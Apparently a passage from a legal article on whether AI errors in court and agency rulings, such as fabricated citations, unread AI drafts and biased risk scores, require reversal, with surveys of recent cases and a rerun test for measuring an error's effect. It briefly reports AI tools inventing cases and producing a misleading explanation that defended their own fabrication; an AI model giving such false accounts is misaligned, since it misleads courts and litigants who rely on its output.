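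In *Nguyen v. United States* (2003), the Supreme Court voted five to four to cancel an appeal panel's decision because the law did not permit one of its three judges to sit. The panel had unanimously upheld the convictions of two people for drug offenses in Guam. Two of its judges were ordinary federal judges with life tenure, but the third came from the federal court of the Northern Mariana Islands, whose judges serve ten-year terms. The defendants had not objected to him before they reached the Supreme Court. The Court sent the appeal to a proper panel, reasoning that the defendants' silence could not give the judge an authority that Congress had withheld. Rehnquist, dissenting, saw no sign that the original panel had treated them unfairly.

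An in-house judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, fined the investment adviser Raymond Lucia $300,000 and barred him from the industry for life. The agency's staff had hired the judge, but the Constitution required the commission itself to appoint him. Lucia objected in time, and in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) the Supreme Court gave him a new hearing without asking whether a properly appointed judge would have reached the same result. The Court also required a different judge, even if the first had since been validly appointed, because he could not be expected to approach the case as if he had never decided it.

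The officers in these cases were human and, as far as anyone showed, competent and fair. If a qualified judge with the wrong kind of appointment cannot decide a case, it is hard to see how a program with no appointment could. The rulings do not cover software that only advises, and they leave unclear whether a decision is valid when an authorized judge signs what the software wrote.

These cases also weaken the objection that automatic reversal is too burdensome. Nguyen needed a new panel of appeal judges rather than a new jury, and *Williams* led only to a rehearing in the state's highest court. In *Waller v. Georgia* (1984), the Supreme Court ordered a judge who had wrongly closed a pretrial hearing about evidence to repeat it in public. Waller would get a new trial only if the hearing turned out differently. Replacing an AI-written ruling can take similarly little work when the witnesses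 have already testified and a proper judge can work from the record. Repeating a jury trial takes far more work and may be less accurate.

### Four AI errors

The table applies Kennedy's three reasons to four errors that AI could introduce into a decision. A risk score is a software estimate of how likely someone is to commit another crime or miss a court date.

| AI error | Does the right protect something besides accuracy? | Is the effect too hard to measure? | Is the result always unfair? |
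|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated case in a ruling | Partly: reliable public law | Usually not, if the issue is purely legal | No |
| Undisclosed AI draft signed unread | Yes: a decision by the authorized person | Yes | Yes, in a court |
| Biased risk score | Yes: equal treatment | Often, if the software is secret | Only if the score in effect decides |
| Missed document | Rarely | Usually not, once someone finds it | No |

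### Fabricated authority

Mixon (2026) argues in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* that fabricated authority should always require reversal, without asking whether the error affected the outcome. James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, wrote the article after reading that a trial judge had signed a proposed order containing invented cases. He thinks the tipsy coachman rule, which saves right results reached for wrong reasons, fails here because a court cannot judge the reasoning behind a decision when it cannot trust the authorities cited.

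Mixon's argument is strong for decisions that the law leaves to the trial judge, such as how to divide parents' time with a child. If a fabricated case supplied an important reason for such a decision, nobody knows how the judge would have decided without it. The argument is weaker for pure questions of law, because appeal judges can look up the real cases themselves.

Suppose 100 rulings each contain a fabricated case, and real law supports the result in 90 of them. Under Mixon's rule, appeal judges would send all 100 back. Under a harmless error test, they would ideally send back only the ten wrong ones. If they recognized only seven of the ten, Mixon's rule would catch three more wrong rulings but require 90 unnecessary repeats, or 30 for each extra one caught. That might be acceptable for two-page orders about a child's home, but not for long trials. It would not be worthwhile if the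 appeal judges missed almost none of the wrong rulings.

Automatic reversal might also lead people to check citations before they file or sign anything. Whether it burdens the right party depends on who introduced the fake citation. If the winning side wrote the order, as often happens, it loses a victory because of an error it helped to cause. If the judge's own software invented the case, the winner loses time and money over an error it did not make. If the losing side supplied the fake, automatic reversal would reward it with a second chance, so Mixon's rule would need an exception.

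The interest in reliable public law is real, given the contamination that Haber describes, but an appeal court can protect it by publicly identifying the fabricated case and correcting the ruling, without changing who wins. Mixon wrote in an earlier column, *Why AI hallucinations prove the legal system works*, that every fabrication in a series of well-known incidents was eventually caught, though only after clients had paid for appeals based on fiction. Nobody can count the fabrications that were never caught, and other people may go on citing them.

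### A draft nobody read

A judge who signs an AI draft without reading it has not decided the case. Even if the draft is excellent, the parties had a right to a decision by someone with authority to make it, as in *Gomez* and *Nguyen*. There is also no way to test whether the error changed the judge's reasoning, because the judge did none. A new judge could read the file and agree with the draft, but that would be a new decision and would not prove that the original error was harmless.

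The obvious objection is that human clerks already draft rulings for judges to sign. *Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026) takes this objection further than the courts have. It discusses an Argentine theft conviction that an appeal court voided in 2025 because the ruling contained a leftover chatbot phrase. A higher court overturned the appeal court's decision in March 2026.

Giammalva Bonfigli considers three differences between clerks and AI and finds none decisive alone. Clerks are identifiable officials whom a court can discipline, but judges also borrow arguments from textbooks, whose authors answer to no court. Clerks know the file and a chatbot may invent facts, but clerks also make mistakes, and a judge can check either kind of draft. Judges are supposed to supervise clerks closely, but some sign clerks' drafts unread. He concludes that the system around clerks matters because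 it allows supervision to be checked, for instance by a court asking a clerk what happened.

He therefore proposes to test whether the judge exercised verifiable critical control, regardless of who or what wrote the draft. Judges would record which tool they used, their queries and its answers. They would verify the content, especially citations, and declare that they had reviewed the text and adopted it as their own reasoning. They would also remove personal data before consulting an outside system and tell the parties that they had used AI.

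This is a better test than asking who typed the words, but a declaration can be false. Giammalva Bonfigli concedes that one would establish who is responsible but would not prove that the control was effective. He also points out that courts currently catch careless judges, since a more careful one would delete the chatbot's phrase. He has similar doubts about a Colombian case, in which a judge printed his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in a ruling about an autistic child's medical fees. The judge said he had reached his decision before asking, which any judge could say, and Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted his account in 2024.

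In 1936 the US Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Agriculture could not set maximum fees for livestock dealers without considering the evidence himself, although assistants could sift and analyze it. "The one who decides must hear," the Court wrote. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court held that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary about how he had reached his decision. A person who suspects that a judge signed an AI draft without reading it may therefore have a right to a decision the judge personally considered, but no way to prove that they didn't get one. A log of the judge's changes to the draft and how long it was open would help without anyone having to question the judge.

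In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on automated scoring under European data protection law, the EU's highest court looked at how much weight the automated process had in the final decision, as Giammalva Bonfigli explains. A decision that a human signs can still count as automated if software largely determined the result.

If a judge's failure to read a draft always voided the ruling, other judges might become reluctant to find that a colleague had not read it. Shepard (2008), in the *Yale Law Journal*, links automatic reversal to a narrowing of legal rights, including a "diminished" meaning of bias. The reluctance should be weaker when the remedy is a new ruling on the same record than when it is releasing a prisoner or repeating a long trial.

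### A biased risk score and a missed document

A risk score might consistently rate members of one ethnic group as more dangerous than their records justify. Equal treatment matters even when it does not change the outcome, which is partly why racial discrimination in choosing a grand jury is a structural error. But in most courtrooms a judge weighs the risk score with other information, and may already have decided to keep the defendant in jail because he fled twice before. That makes a biased score look more like Fulminante's confession than like the mayor's $12 fee.

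If the judge routinely follows the score, or a rule automatically detains everyone above a certain number, the software is almost making the decision itself. Its bias would push every decision about the group in the same direction, much as the fee pushed the mayor toward conviction. *Tumey* would be the better precedent, even though the software has no motive.

To measure an error's effect, an expert needs enough access to correct the software and recalculate the score. The score might drop from 8 to 7, with no consequence, or from 8 to 3, which could change the decision. Vendors often prevent this test by claiming trade secrecy. According to the Justice Speakers Institute, courts and agencies have rarely defined what vendors must disclose, and the secrecy keeps defendants from challenging the result. A government that chooses secret software should not benefit from the fact that nobody can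 measure the effect of its errors. If it will not disclose enough for a test, courts could reasonably treat the effect as unmeasurable and order a new decision without the score.

A missed document is normally a trial error. Suppose an AI summary of a benefits file leaves out a doctor's letter. A reviewer can read the letter and ask whether it would have mattered, much as courts do when a judge has wrongly excluded evidence. The letter may repeat what three others say, or it may be the only proof that the applicant cannot work. Finding out that it is missing is the difficult part. If the system dropped the applicant's entire submission, the error would be closer to structural, because nobody would have considered the applicant's side.

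### Arbitrariness as a dividing line

In *Harmless AI Error*, Aidid proposes an "AI error threshold" that would sort AI errors by arbitrariness. Courts would apply the usual harmless error test to some errors and a heightened scrutiny, close to that for structural errors, to others. Aidid worries that the technical character of AI errors, some of which arise when language models convert words to numbers and back, may obscure constitutional violations.

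In ordinary legal usage, a decision is arbitrary if no relevant reason supports it. A clerk who overlooks a letter stuck to the back of another page has made an understandable mistake, and a reviewer can guess what else that clerk might have missed. If an AI system fails to use a legible letter and then reads it correctly on a second attempt, the reviewer has less idea what else it missed. Aidid (2024), in *Toward an Ethical Human-Computer Division of Labor in Law Practice*, distinguishes deterministic technologies, which always give the same output for the same input, from probabilistic ones. Closer scrutiny makes sense when one visible error may indicate hidden ones.

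But arbitrariness is different from harm. An invented page number in a footnote is arbitrary and almost always trivial. A risk score that overstates one group's risk by a fixed formula is consistent, and in that sense less arbitrary, yet it may keep thousands of people in jail. Aidid's threshold could still cover the score if arbitrariness includes treating people differently for no relevant reason. Courts would have to choose between these meanings before they could apply the test consistently.

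The proposal also fits poorly with *Neder*. The Supreme Court classifies errors by type when deciding which ones void a decision whatever their effect, but a court would often have to investigate a particular AI error, perhaps by rerunning the system, to find out whether it was arbitrary. Courts could avoid some of that work by using arbitrariness to assign the burden of proof. The side defending the decision would have to show that an unexplained AI error did not spread to the rest of the reasoning. If that side could not show this, the court would order a fresh decision.

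## What courts have done with rulings that contain AI errors

Since 2025, appeal courts in several countries have had to decide what to do with rulings that contain invented cases or other traces of AI. Some cancelled the ruling without asking whether the error had affected it. Others wanted evidence of harm, or refused to help a party who had not objected in time. Most of the errors are fabricated citations, probably because they are the easiest to prove, since anyone can look up a citation and see that the source doesn't exist.

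### Cancelled without asking about the result

Hannah Payne received a sentence of life plus 13 years in Georgia for murdering and falsely imprisoning Kenneth Herring and for a firearm offense. She asked the trial judge for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, the prosecutor handling the case, used AI to draft an order for the judge and her briefs opposing the request. In September 2025 the judge denied the request in an order that was largely Leslie's work. Nine of its citations were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point.

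At a hearing in March 2026, the justices of Georgia's highest court asked Leslie whether her draft order had contained those citations. She said she did not believe so and added, "That order was revised." The justices pointed out that the same cases appeared in her own briefs. Nine days later she admitted that she had used AI for both the briefs and the draft order without checking the citations, and she listed twelve more bad ones. The justices found at least one other that she had not listed.

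In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one that contains no fake cases and is not drafted by either side's lawyers. Its only stated reason was that the order contained "numerous fictitious or misattributed case citations". The court did not call this a structural error or ask whether genuine law would support the same result. It also suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months and admonished her and her office. Two justices dissented, but only from the criticism of the district attorney.

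Payne's conviction still stands. She has won a new ruling on her request, but the same judge may well refuse it again. This remedy takes little work because no witness has to testify again, but it makes Payne wait longer. The justices complained that the misconduct had "sidetracked" them from deciding her appeal, and if that appeal has merit, she is spending the extra months in prison because of the prosecutor's mistake.

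The justices' reasoning also applies to errors made without AI. Lawyers were citing real cases for things those cases do not say long before chatbots existed, and courts normally treat a misread precedent as an ordinary legal error that may be harmless. The word "numerous" may keep *Payne* from changing that, but the justices did not say how many bad citations count as numerous.

The Georgia Court of Appeals, a lower court, had given a fuller reason a year earlier in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case. It threw out an order after the wife pointed out on appeal that the order relied on two nonexistent cases. The court reasoned that the fake cases made the order defective on its face and prevented meaningful review, according to a later California court opinion reprinted in *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, a State Bar of California seminar packet for lawyers. This resembles one of the reasons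 in *Weaver* for treating an error as structural, namely that its effect is too hard to measure.

In April 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award that contained AI errors without asking whether the errors had changed the result.

### India's rule against any fake precedent

Indian courts have tried both approaches within six months. In a property dispute in Vijayawada, the trial court appointed a lawyer to report on the physical features of the land, and Gummadi Usha Rani and another defendant objected to his report. In August 2025 the trial judge rejected their objections, citing four precedents that do not exist, including one dated 1071. The judge later explained that he had used AI for the first time and had believed the cases were real, according to the news report *HC warns judges against use of AI in judgements*.

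The defendants spotted the fakes and went to the Andhra Pradesh High Court. Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari agreed that the cases did not exist but upheld the order in January 2026. LiveLaw's *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Citations Doesn't Vitiate Order If Correct Law Applied* quotes him as writing that the "mere mentioning" of nonexistent rulings is no reason to set an order aside. Under his test, which is very close to the tipsy coachman rule, a higher court should step in only if the fakes led the judge to apply the wrong law or misapply the right law.

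India's Supreme Court took a harsher view the next month in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026). Two judges declared that basing a decision on fake judgments is misconduct, "not an error in the decision making", and temporarily barred the trial court from acting on the disputed report. Calling the error misconduct bears on what should happen to the judge but leaves open what should happen to the ruling, because a judge can deserve discipline for a decision that was correct.

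In May the two judges asked the Bar Council of India, which regulates the country's lawyers, to form an expert committee, and set another hearing for May 26 (Shrivastava, 2026, *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*). That is the last reported stage of Gummadi's own case.

The same two judges settled the principle on July 2 in a different case. Pooja Ramesh Singh was a director of Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's loans from Jammu and Kashmir Bank. When the borrower defaulted, the bank asked a company law tribunal to open insolvency proceedings against Essel. The tribunal agreed in August 2024, relying on six supposed precedents, and appointed an outside professional to run the process. Three of the precedents did not exist, and the other three were real judgments, one cited under the wrong name, with invented paragraphs added.

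The bank swore that its lawyers had not supplied the fakes and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. An appeal tribunal then upheld the order and repeated the list of six without noticing that they were fake. Singh's lawyer, Madhavi Divan, told the Supreme Court about them.

In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India held that a decision that relies on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not they affected the result, and that even "an iota" is enough. The judges compared fake precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. They cancelled both tribunals' orders and asked the first tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks, but expressed no opinion on who should win.

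The case shows the drawbacks of such a strict rule. The appeal tribunal had also given a genuine reason for its decision, which was that a clause in the guarantee said it would survive a merger. A court applying a harmless error test could have asked whether that clause alone was enough to decide the case. Instead, the bank has to argue its application again because of invented cases that it says it had nothing to do with. Losing parties in India now have good reason to check every citation in a ruling, since one invented case among thirty real ones would void it.

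On the other hand, judges can apply the rule without guessing what the tribunal would have done, and the tribunal's entire list of precedents was tainted, which makes this a poor case for leniency. The rule also covers only fake material that someone presents as a court precedent, so a ruling with an AI-generated factual mistake would not automatically fall under it. The phrase "no decision" could in theory undermine old rulings that nobody appealed, but the judges also wrote that such decisions "are to be set aside", which suggests they remain in force until a court sets them aside.

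Tilhari's test depends on the question that the Supreme Court now considers irrelevant, so his ruling in Gummadi's case seems unlikely to survive.

### How a fake case becomes official

California's leading case on the subject is about a dog. Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Munoz had ended their domestic partnership in 2022, and two years later he asked a San Diego family court for shared custody of Kyra. The court refused in an order that relied on *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a 1984 decision of the California Supreme Court. There is no such case, and the citation belongs to a criminal appeal. The published opinion traces how *Twigg* got into the order:

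1. A blogger called Sassafras Patterdale described *Twigg* as a "watershed" case in a Reddit article about pet custody.
2. A paralegal friend sent the article to Munoz. Her cousin Roxanne Bonar, a lawyer who was representing her for free, heard about it at a family dinner.
3. Bonar cited *Twigg* in a letter to Torres's lawyer, together with a second fake, *Marriage of Teegarden*. Munoz cited *Twigg* in a declaration to the court.
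4. Torres's side filed a reply and did not mention that the case was fictional.
5. After a hearing, the court commissioner ruled for Munoz and told Torres's lawyer to write up the order. The lawyer put in both fake cases, and the commissioner approved it.
6. Torres missed a deadline in his appeal and asked the Court of Appeal to revive it. Bonar cited both cases in opposing him, and the court denied his request.

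Torres's lawyer looked for the cases only then, and reported that they did not exist. Bonar called the accusation "baseless" and blamed the other side's "incompetence". To prove that *Twigg* was real, she supplied two more citations and an exact decision date, all false. She later conceded that she might have got some of this from AI tools. The court fined her $5,000.

The term for this process comes from *Citation Laundering* (2026) by James Mixon, the court attorney who favors automatic reversal for fabricated authority. Mixon writes that a fake case gains credibility each time it passes through a legitimate document, because each reader assumes that an earlier one has checked it. Bonar said she had assumed that citations in the court's official record "had already been vetted". Mixon compares her to someone who buys a house relying on the public record of who owns it. The law protects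 that buyer if the record is wrong, because commerce depends on such trust. It does not similarly protect a lawyer who trusts a citation in a court record, and Mixon thinks it never should.

The order therefore made the fake harder to catch than it had been in the Reddit post. Several people handled *Twigg*, but none of them looked it up, so they provided hardly any more protection than one person would have. The Court of Appeal itself denied Torres's first request after receiving a filing that cited both fakes, and its opinion does not suggest that anyone there noticed them at that stage.

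The judges thought AI had apparently generated *Teegarden*, but nobody established where the blogger got *Twigg*, so AI may not have invented it. AI's clearer contribution probably came later, when Bonar needed details to defend the fake. Something similar happened in Britain, according to a footnote in the Supreme Court of India's July ruling. When an English judge questioned a statutory quotation that a law firm's AI program had made up, the firm replied with a misleading explanation that the program had also produced. Asking an AI tool whether something it made up is real can produce a second, more detailed error.

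The Court of Appeal had "no difficulty" finding that the family court had made a mistake. Relying on fictional cases in any material way is an abuse of discretion, which means it is outside the range of choices the law leaves to a judge. The judges wrote that the commissioner might have reached the same result using real law, but that the fictional cases "may have influenced the weight" given to the former couple's well-being.

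Torres still lost because he had forfeited the complaint. His own lawyer had written the order and had a duty to check it, and the judges were confident that a timely objection would have prevented the error. They could have overlooked the forfeiture but declined because that would have excused the lawyer's breach of duty.

Some trial courts commonly require a party's lawyer to draft the order, according to *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Torres's lawyer was supposed to record the commissioner's decision and had no reason to strengthen it. The hearing was not transcribed, so it is impossible to tell whether the commissioner mentioned the fake cases aloud or the lawyer copied them from the other side's papers. If she copied them, she supplied false support for a ruling against her own client.

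Forfeiture is defensible here because Torres's lawyer had the citations for months and could have checked them in minutes. But the rule makes clients bear the consequences of their lawyers' carelessness. That may be tolerable in a dispute over visits to a dog, but it would be much harsher for a parent who lost custody of a child in the same way. The judges described the circumstances as "highly unusual" but did not discuss how much the stakes should matter.

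The opinion also exposed a gap in California's rules. Under a state standard in effect since September 2025, judges who use generative AI should verify its output, including material that others prepare for them. Mixon reads this as covering draft orders from lawyers, but on the day his article appeared, the Court of Appeal amended its opinion to say that the standard seems to apply only when judges or their own staff use AI. The court added that checking the citations in lawyers' draft orders is equally important.

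### A warning the judge ignored

The next California case is worse because someone did check. A mother named Bethany asked a court in Fresno for a protective order for her son, H.C., alleging that his father, Rudy, had hit him. Rudy denied any abuse. After four days of evidence, Rudy's lawyer filed a closing brief with two serious errors. It quoted a 2005 case, *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.*, that does not exist, although a 2004 case of that name covers a different subject. It also stated that abuse requires a reasonable fear of imminent serious injury. Under the statute, that is only one of four kinds of abuse, and intentionally or recklessly hurting someone is another.

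Bethany's lawyer pointed out both errors to the judge. In December 2024 the judge ruled for Rudy and copied the faulty passage into the ruling almost word for word, changing "Bethany" to "Mother". The copy even reproduced a missing space after a section symbol.

In *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), three judges of the California Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge's decision. They adopted the view that relying on fictional cases is an abuse of discretion, but they also considered prejudice and found their "confidence in the outcome" sufficiently undermined. That wording is close to the *Strickland* test for ineffective counsel. They also reversed because the trial judge had never answered a formal request to explain the decision, which made it harder to review. They sent the case to a different trial judge.

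They did not say which of the two errors in the brief caused the harm, but it was probably the misreading of the statute. The invented quotation was close to real law, since a genuine 2009 decision, *Nadkarni*, defines "disturbing the peace" in nearly the same words. The misreading could have decided the case. If the judge believed Bethany's allegation that Rudy had hit the boy but thought the law also required fear of serious injury, the judge would wrongly deny the request. A reader checking for AI errors would look first at the fake case and might miss the misreading.

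The appeal judges did not say whether AI had produced either error. The opinion is unpublished, so under California's rules lawyers generally cannot cite it as precedent.

### Annulled and restored in Argentina

In June 2025, a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, convicted Raúl Payalef of breaking into an apartment and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars, and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The case involved no fake precedents and depended on footage from security cameras near the apartment. A police officer said he recognized Payalef and his car in the footage, and an expert compared the images with photographs of him. Payalef's lawyer challenged how the police had collected the footage and the date on the expert's report, and complained that prosecutors had never played the video at the trial.

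In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel were reading how the trial judge had dealt with these objections when they noticed a line just above Part IV of the ruling. In translation, it reads: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste." Neither side had mentioned the line. The appeal judges annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

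Judge Carina Estefanía, who gave the first opinion, reasoned that the trial judge had used a chatbot on Part IV, which was central to the case because it upheld the two most important pieces of evidence. He had not disclosed which tool he used or what he asked it, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could follow his reasoning. He had also signed the ruling with the chatbot's message still in it, which suggested that he had supervised the tool badly or not at all. She concluded that he had probably delegated the decision, and that people have a right to a decision by a human judge appointed by law. He also appeared to have broken the province's rules on AI by failing to protect the names of the people involved.

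Prosecutors appealed, and on March 13, 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that a court may annul a ruling only if the irregularity substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete prejudice. The court found that the judge had breached his duty by breaking the AI rules, but that those rules do not create a new ground for annulment. It said appeal judges should review a judge's published reasons and not how the judge arrived at them, because deliberation is secret and judges need not account for the materials they use. It also said that being unable to reconstruct how the judge wrote the ruling does not prove that a machine took his place.

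The decision restored the conviction but sent the case back to the Esquel appeal court for new judges to decide the defense's original complaints.

There is a good argument for the higher court's position. An appeal judge can read the reasons in Part IV and decide whether they are sound, whoever wrote them. If they are, a new trial would mean recalling every witness because of one embarrassing line. The first appeal court had also barred prosecutors from showing the videos at the new trial because they had failed to show them at the first, so a guilty man could have gone free for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

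The test's weakness is that it is unclear how anyone could satisfy it. To show that a judge handed his decision to a chatbot, a defendant needs evidence of how the judge worked, which the court has declared off limits. Giammalva Bonfigli's proposal that judges keep a record of their queries would supply that evidence, but under this ruling a judge has no duty to include such a record in the judgment.

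The text may contain a more promising complaint than the leftover line, because it includes an error whose effect the new panel can examine. Part IV refers to the video as evidence that prosecutors had "presented and reproduced", but Martín Zacchino, another of the first appeal judges, noted that nobody had played it at the trial. The highest court did not mention this. The phrase could be careless wording by the judge or the chatbot, or it could mean that the judge relied on a mistaken idea of what he had seen in court.

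### Disputes without a ruling on AI

AI errors are harder to correct in arbitration, because courts can overturn an arbitrator's decision on only a few grounds. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, LaPaglia, a customer of the video game company Valve, asked a federal court in California to cancel an award, arguing that the arbitrator had let AI decide the case. The award contained statements that neither side had made or proved, including one that the children's game Roblox was succeeding with "more mature content like horror elements". LaPaglia's lawyers compared the AI to an unqualified impostor whose presence on an arbitration panel had been enough for a court to cancel an earlier award.

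The evidence of AI use was thin. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI wrote the Roblox paragraph, and it replied that the passage was probably AI-generated. A chatbot's opinion of a paragraph's style proves very little, and people also write clumsy sentences with wrong facts. Valve answered that the complaint concerned one paragraph of a 27-page award, that LaPaglia's previous lawyer had been in trouble for AI fabrications, and that the petition misquoted an 1853 case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) traced the quotation to an old annotation that appears on the website of a legal AI company.

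Bloomberg Law's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes the case as the first in which a party asked a court whether using AI to draft an award can invalidate it. In December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition without answering that question because the amount at stake did not exceed the $75,000 threshold for the federal court to hear the case.

Two US federal judges corrected their own rulings without an appeal. In July 2025 Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case, and Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programs. Lawyers in both cases had pointed out mistakes, such as invented quotations. Both judges later told a US senator that a junior staff member had used AI and that the draft had gone out before the usual checks. This was much quicker than an appeal, but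 it works only if the parties can see the error and the judge is willing to admit it. The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel cited Neals's withdrawal as the closest foreign precedent it could find.

### The cases compared

| Test | Case | Error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inquiry into the result | *Payne* (Georgia, 2026) | Fake and misattributed cases in a prosecutor's draft order | New order required |
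| No inquiry into the result | *Shahid* (Georgia, 2025) | Fake cases in a divorce order | Order thrown out |
| No inquiry into the result | *ARIHQ* (Quebec, 2026) | AI errors in an arbitration award | Award annulled |
| No inquiry into the result | *Pooja Ramesh Singh* (India, 2026) | Fake precedents from a tribunal's own research | Two orders cancelled |
| Was the law correct anyway? | *Gummadi* (India, 2026) | Fake precedents from the judge's own research | Upheld by the High Court; Supreme Court case pending when last reported |
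| Forfeiture | *Campos and Munoz* (California, 2026) | Fake cases in the losing side's draft order | Upheld |
| Confidence in the outcome | *H.C.* (California, 2026) | Fake case and misread statute, copied from a brief | Reversed; new judge |
| Substantial effect or concrete prejudice | *Payalef* (Argentina, 2026) | Leftover chatbot phrase | Annulled, then restored |
| None reached | *LaPaglia* (US federal court, 2025) | Alleged AI drafting of an award | Dismissed |
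| Judge's own correction | Neals and Wingate (US federal courts, 2025) | Invented quotations and other mistakes | Rulings replaced |

When a decision is easy to redo, courts seem most willing to skip the question of whether the error caused harm. In *Payne* and *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, a judge or tribunal can decide again from the papers. Only one court, in Esquel, ordered a whole new criminal trial, and a higher court overruled it. But the Esquel ruling contained a suspicious phrase and no fake precedent, so the type of error could explain the difference just as well.

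Even the successful challenges took a long time. Payne's order stood for almost eight months, and the insolvency order against Essel stood for twenty-two. The refusal to protect H.C. stood for seventeen months, and if he did need protection during that time, no later order can provide it retroactively. Neals and Wingate, by contrast, replaced their rulings within weeks.

The eleven disputes in the table come from several legal systems and are far from a random sample. Each came to light because the text contained something visibly odd and somebody had the means to challenge it. None concerns an omission, although an omission could easily do more harm than a fake citation. The opinions also don't record what happened when the judge or tribunal decided again, so they cannot show how often the AI error had changed the result.

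## Testing whether an AI's mistake changed the result

Anyone with the right records can test whether an AI's mistake changed a decision by correcting the mistake, running the model again many times, and counting how often the outcome changes. An appeal court cannot repeat a trial with a fake precedent or an improper letter removed, so its judges have to imagine how the trial would have gone without it.

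### How the test works

Suppose an agency's AI model has denied a woman disability benefits. The model worked from an AI-written summary of her file, which wrongly says that she held a job last year. The agency could test the effect of that sentence in five steps:

1. Preserve everything that produced the denial: the exact version of the model, its settings, its instructions and every document it received.
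2. Correct the false sentence in a copy of the summary and change nothing else.
3. Run the original and the corrected version many times each, under the same conditions.
4. Count the denials in each set and subtract.
5. Report the difference with an interval, meaning the range of effects that fits the results reasonably well, because another batch of runs would give slightly different counts.

The closest published experiment is by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They gave language models requests for refunds, repairs and insurance payments, along with a written policy and three similar past cases, and changed only the decisions recorded for those cases. One Airbnb guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six runs when the three past cases were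 recorded as denials, and in all six when they were recorded as approvals.

Across 65 requests, the same switch raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 29 to 49. All 65 were close calls, so errors in ordinary files would probably change fewer decisions. Yao and colleagues detected no such shift toward the recorded decisions in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, the largest Anthropic and OpenAI models they tested.

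The experiment also shows that step 2 is harder than it looks. When the researchers deleted the recorded decisions instead of changing them, the facts of the past cases still affected the outcome. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. Someone who removes a fake precedent from a file therefore has to choose between leaving a gap and putting a real case in its place, and it would be sensible to test both. Telling the model to disregard the error is not enough, since a warning that past decisions might be wrong only cut the effect on DeepSeek from 39 points to 22.

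### A worked example

Say the agency runs each version 100 times and gets 80 denials with the false sentence and 55 without it. The difference is 25 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one batch to another, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 points.

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 12.5 to 37.5 points. It lies entirely above zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

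The same calculation as in the robbery example gives a 31 percent chance (25/80) that the false sentence changed this woman's result, with an interval of roughly 16 to 44 percent.

Whether the mistake counts as harmless at 31 percent depends on the test. With that example's illustrative limits, this is too high under *Chapman* (5 percent) and *Kotteakos* (20 percent) but acceptable under *Strickland* (40 percent). The woman would get a new decision if the agency had to prove the mistake harmless, but not if she had to prove it harmed her.

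The burden of proof matters even more because the interval contains both 20 and 40 percent. After 100 runs each way, the agency cannot show that the true figure is below 20 percent, and the woman cannot show that it is above 40. With 400 runs each way and the same denial rates, the interval would shrink to about 24 to 38 percent, between the two limits.

The test also shows how much the denial depended on chance. With the correct summary, the model denied the claim 55 times and approved it 45 times. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) recounts that Virginia's highest court permanently removed a judge who had decided a child custody case by tossing a coin. An agency that finds a split this close has good reason to reconsider the claim even if the mistake counts as harmless.

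### Answers that vary between runs

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built 500 questions from federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one, and asked three models each question 20 times. They set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness in the models' choice of words. Claude 3.5 still named different winners on 11 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50 percent. A question counted even if only one of the 20 answers differed from the rest. A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave to the competing arguments.

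Identical prompts give different outputs at temperature zero mainly because server load varies, according to research by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch slightly alters the arithmetic. *GYROval* (2026) recounts that the company got 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of the same prompt. With modified software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software processed about a third less text in the same time.

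Switching off the randomness would make the rerun test easier to check but less informative. Each version would then produce either 0 or 100 denials, so the agency could not tell a close decision from a clear one.

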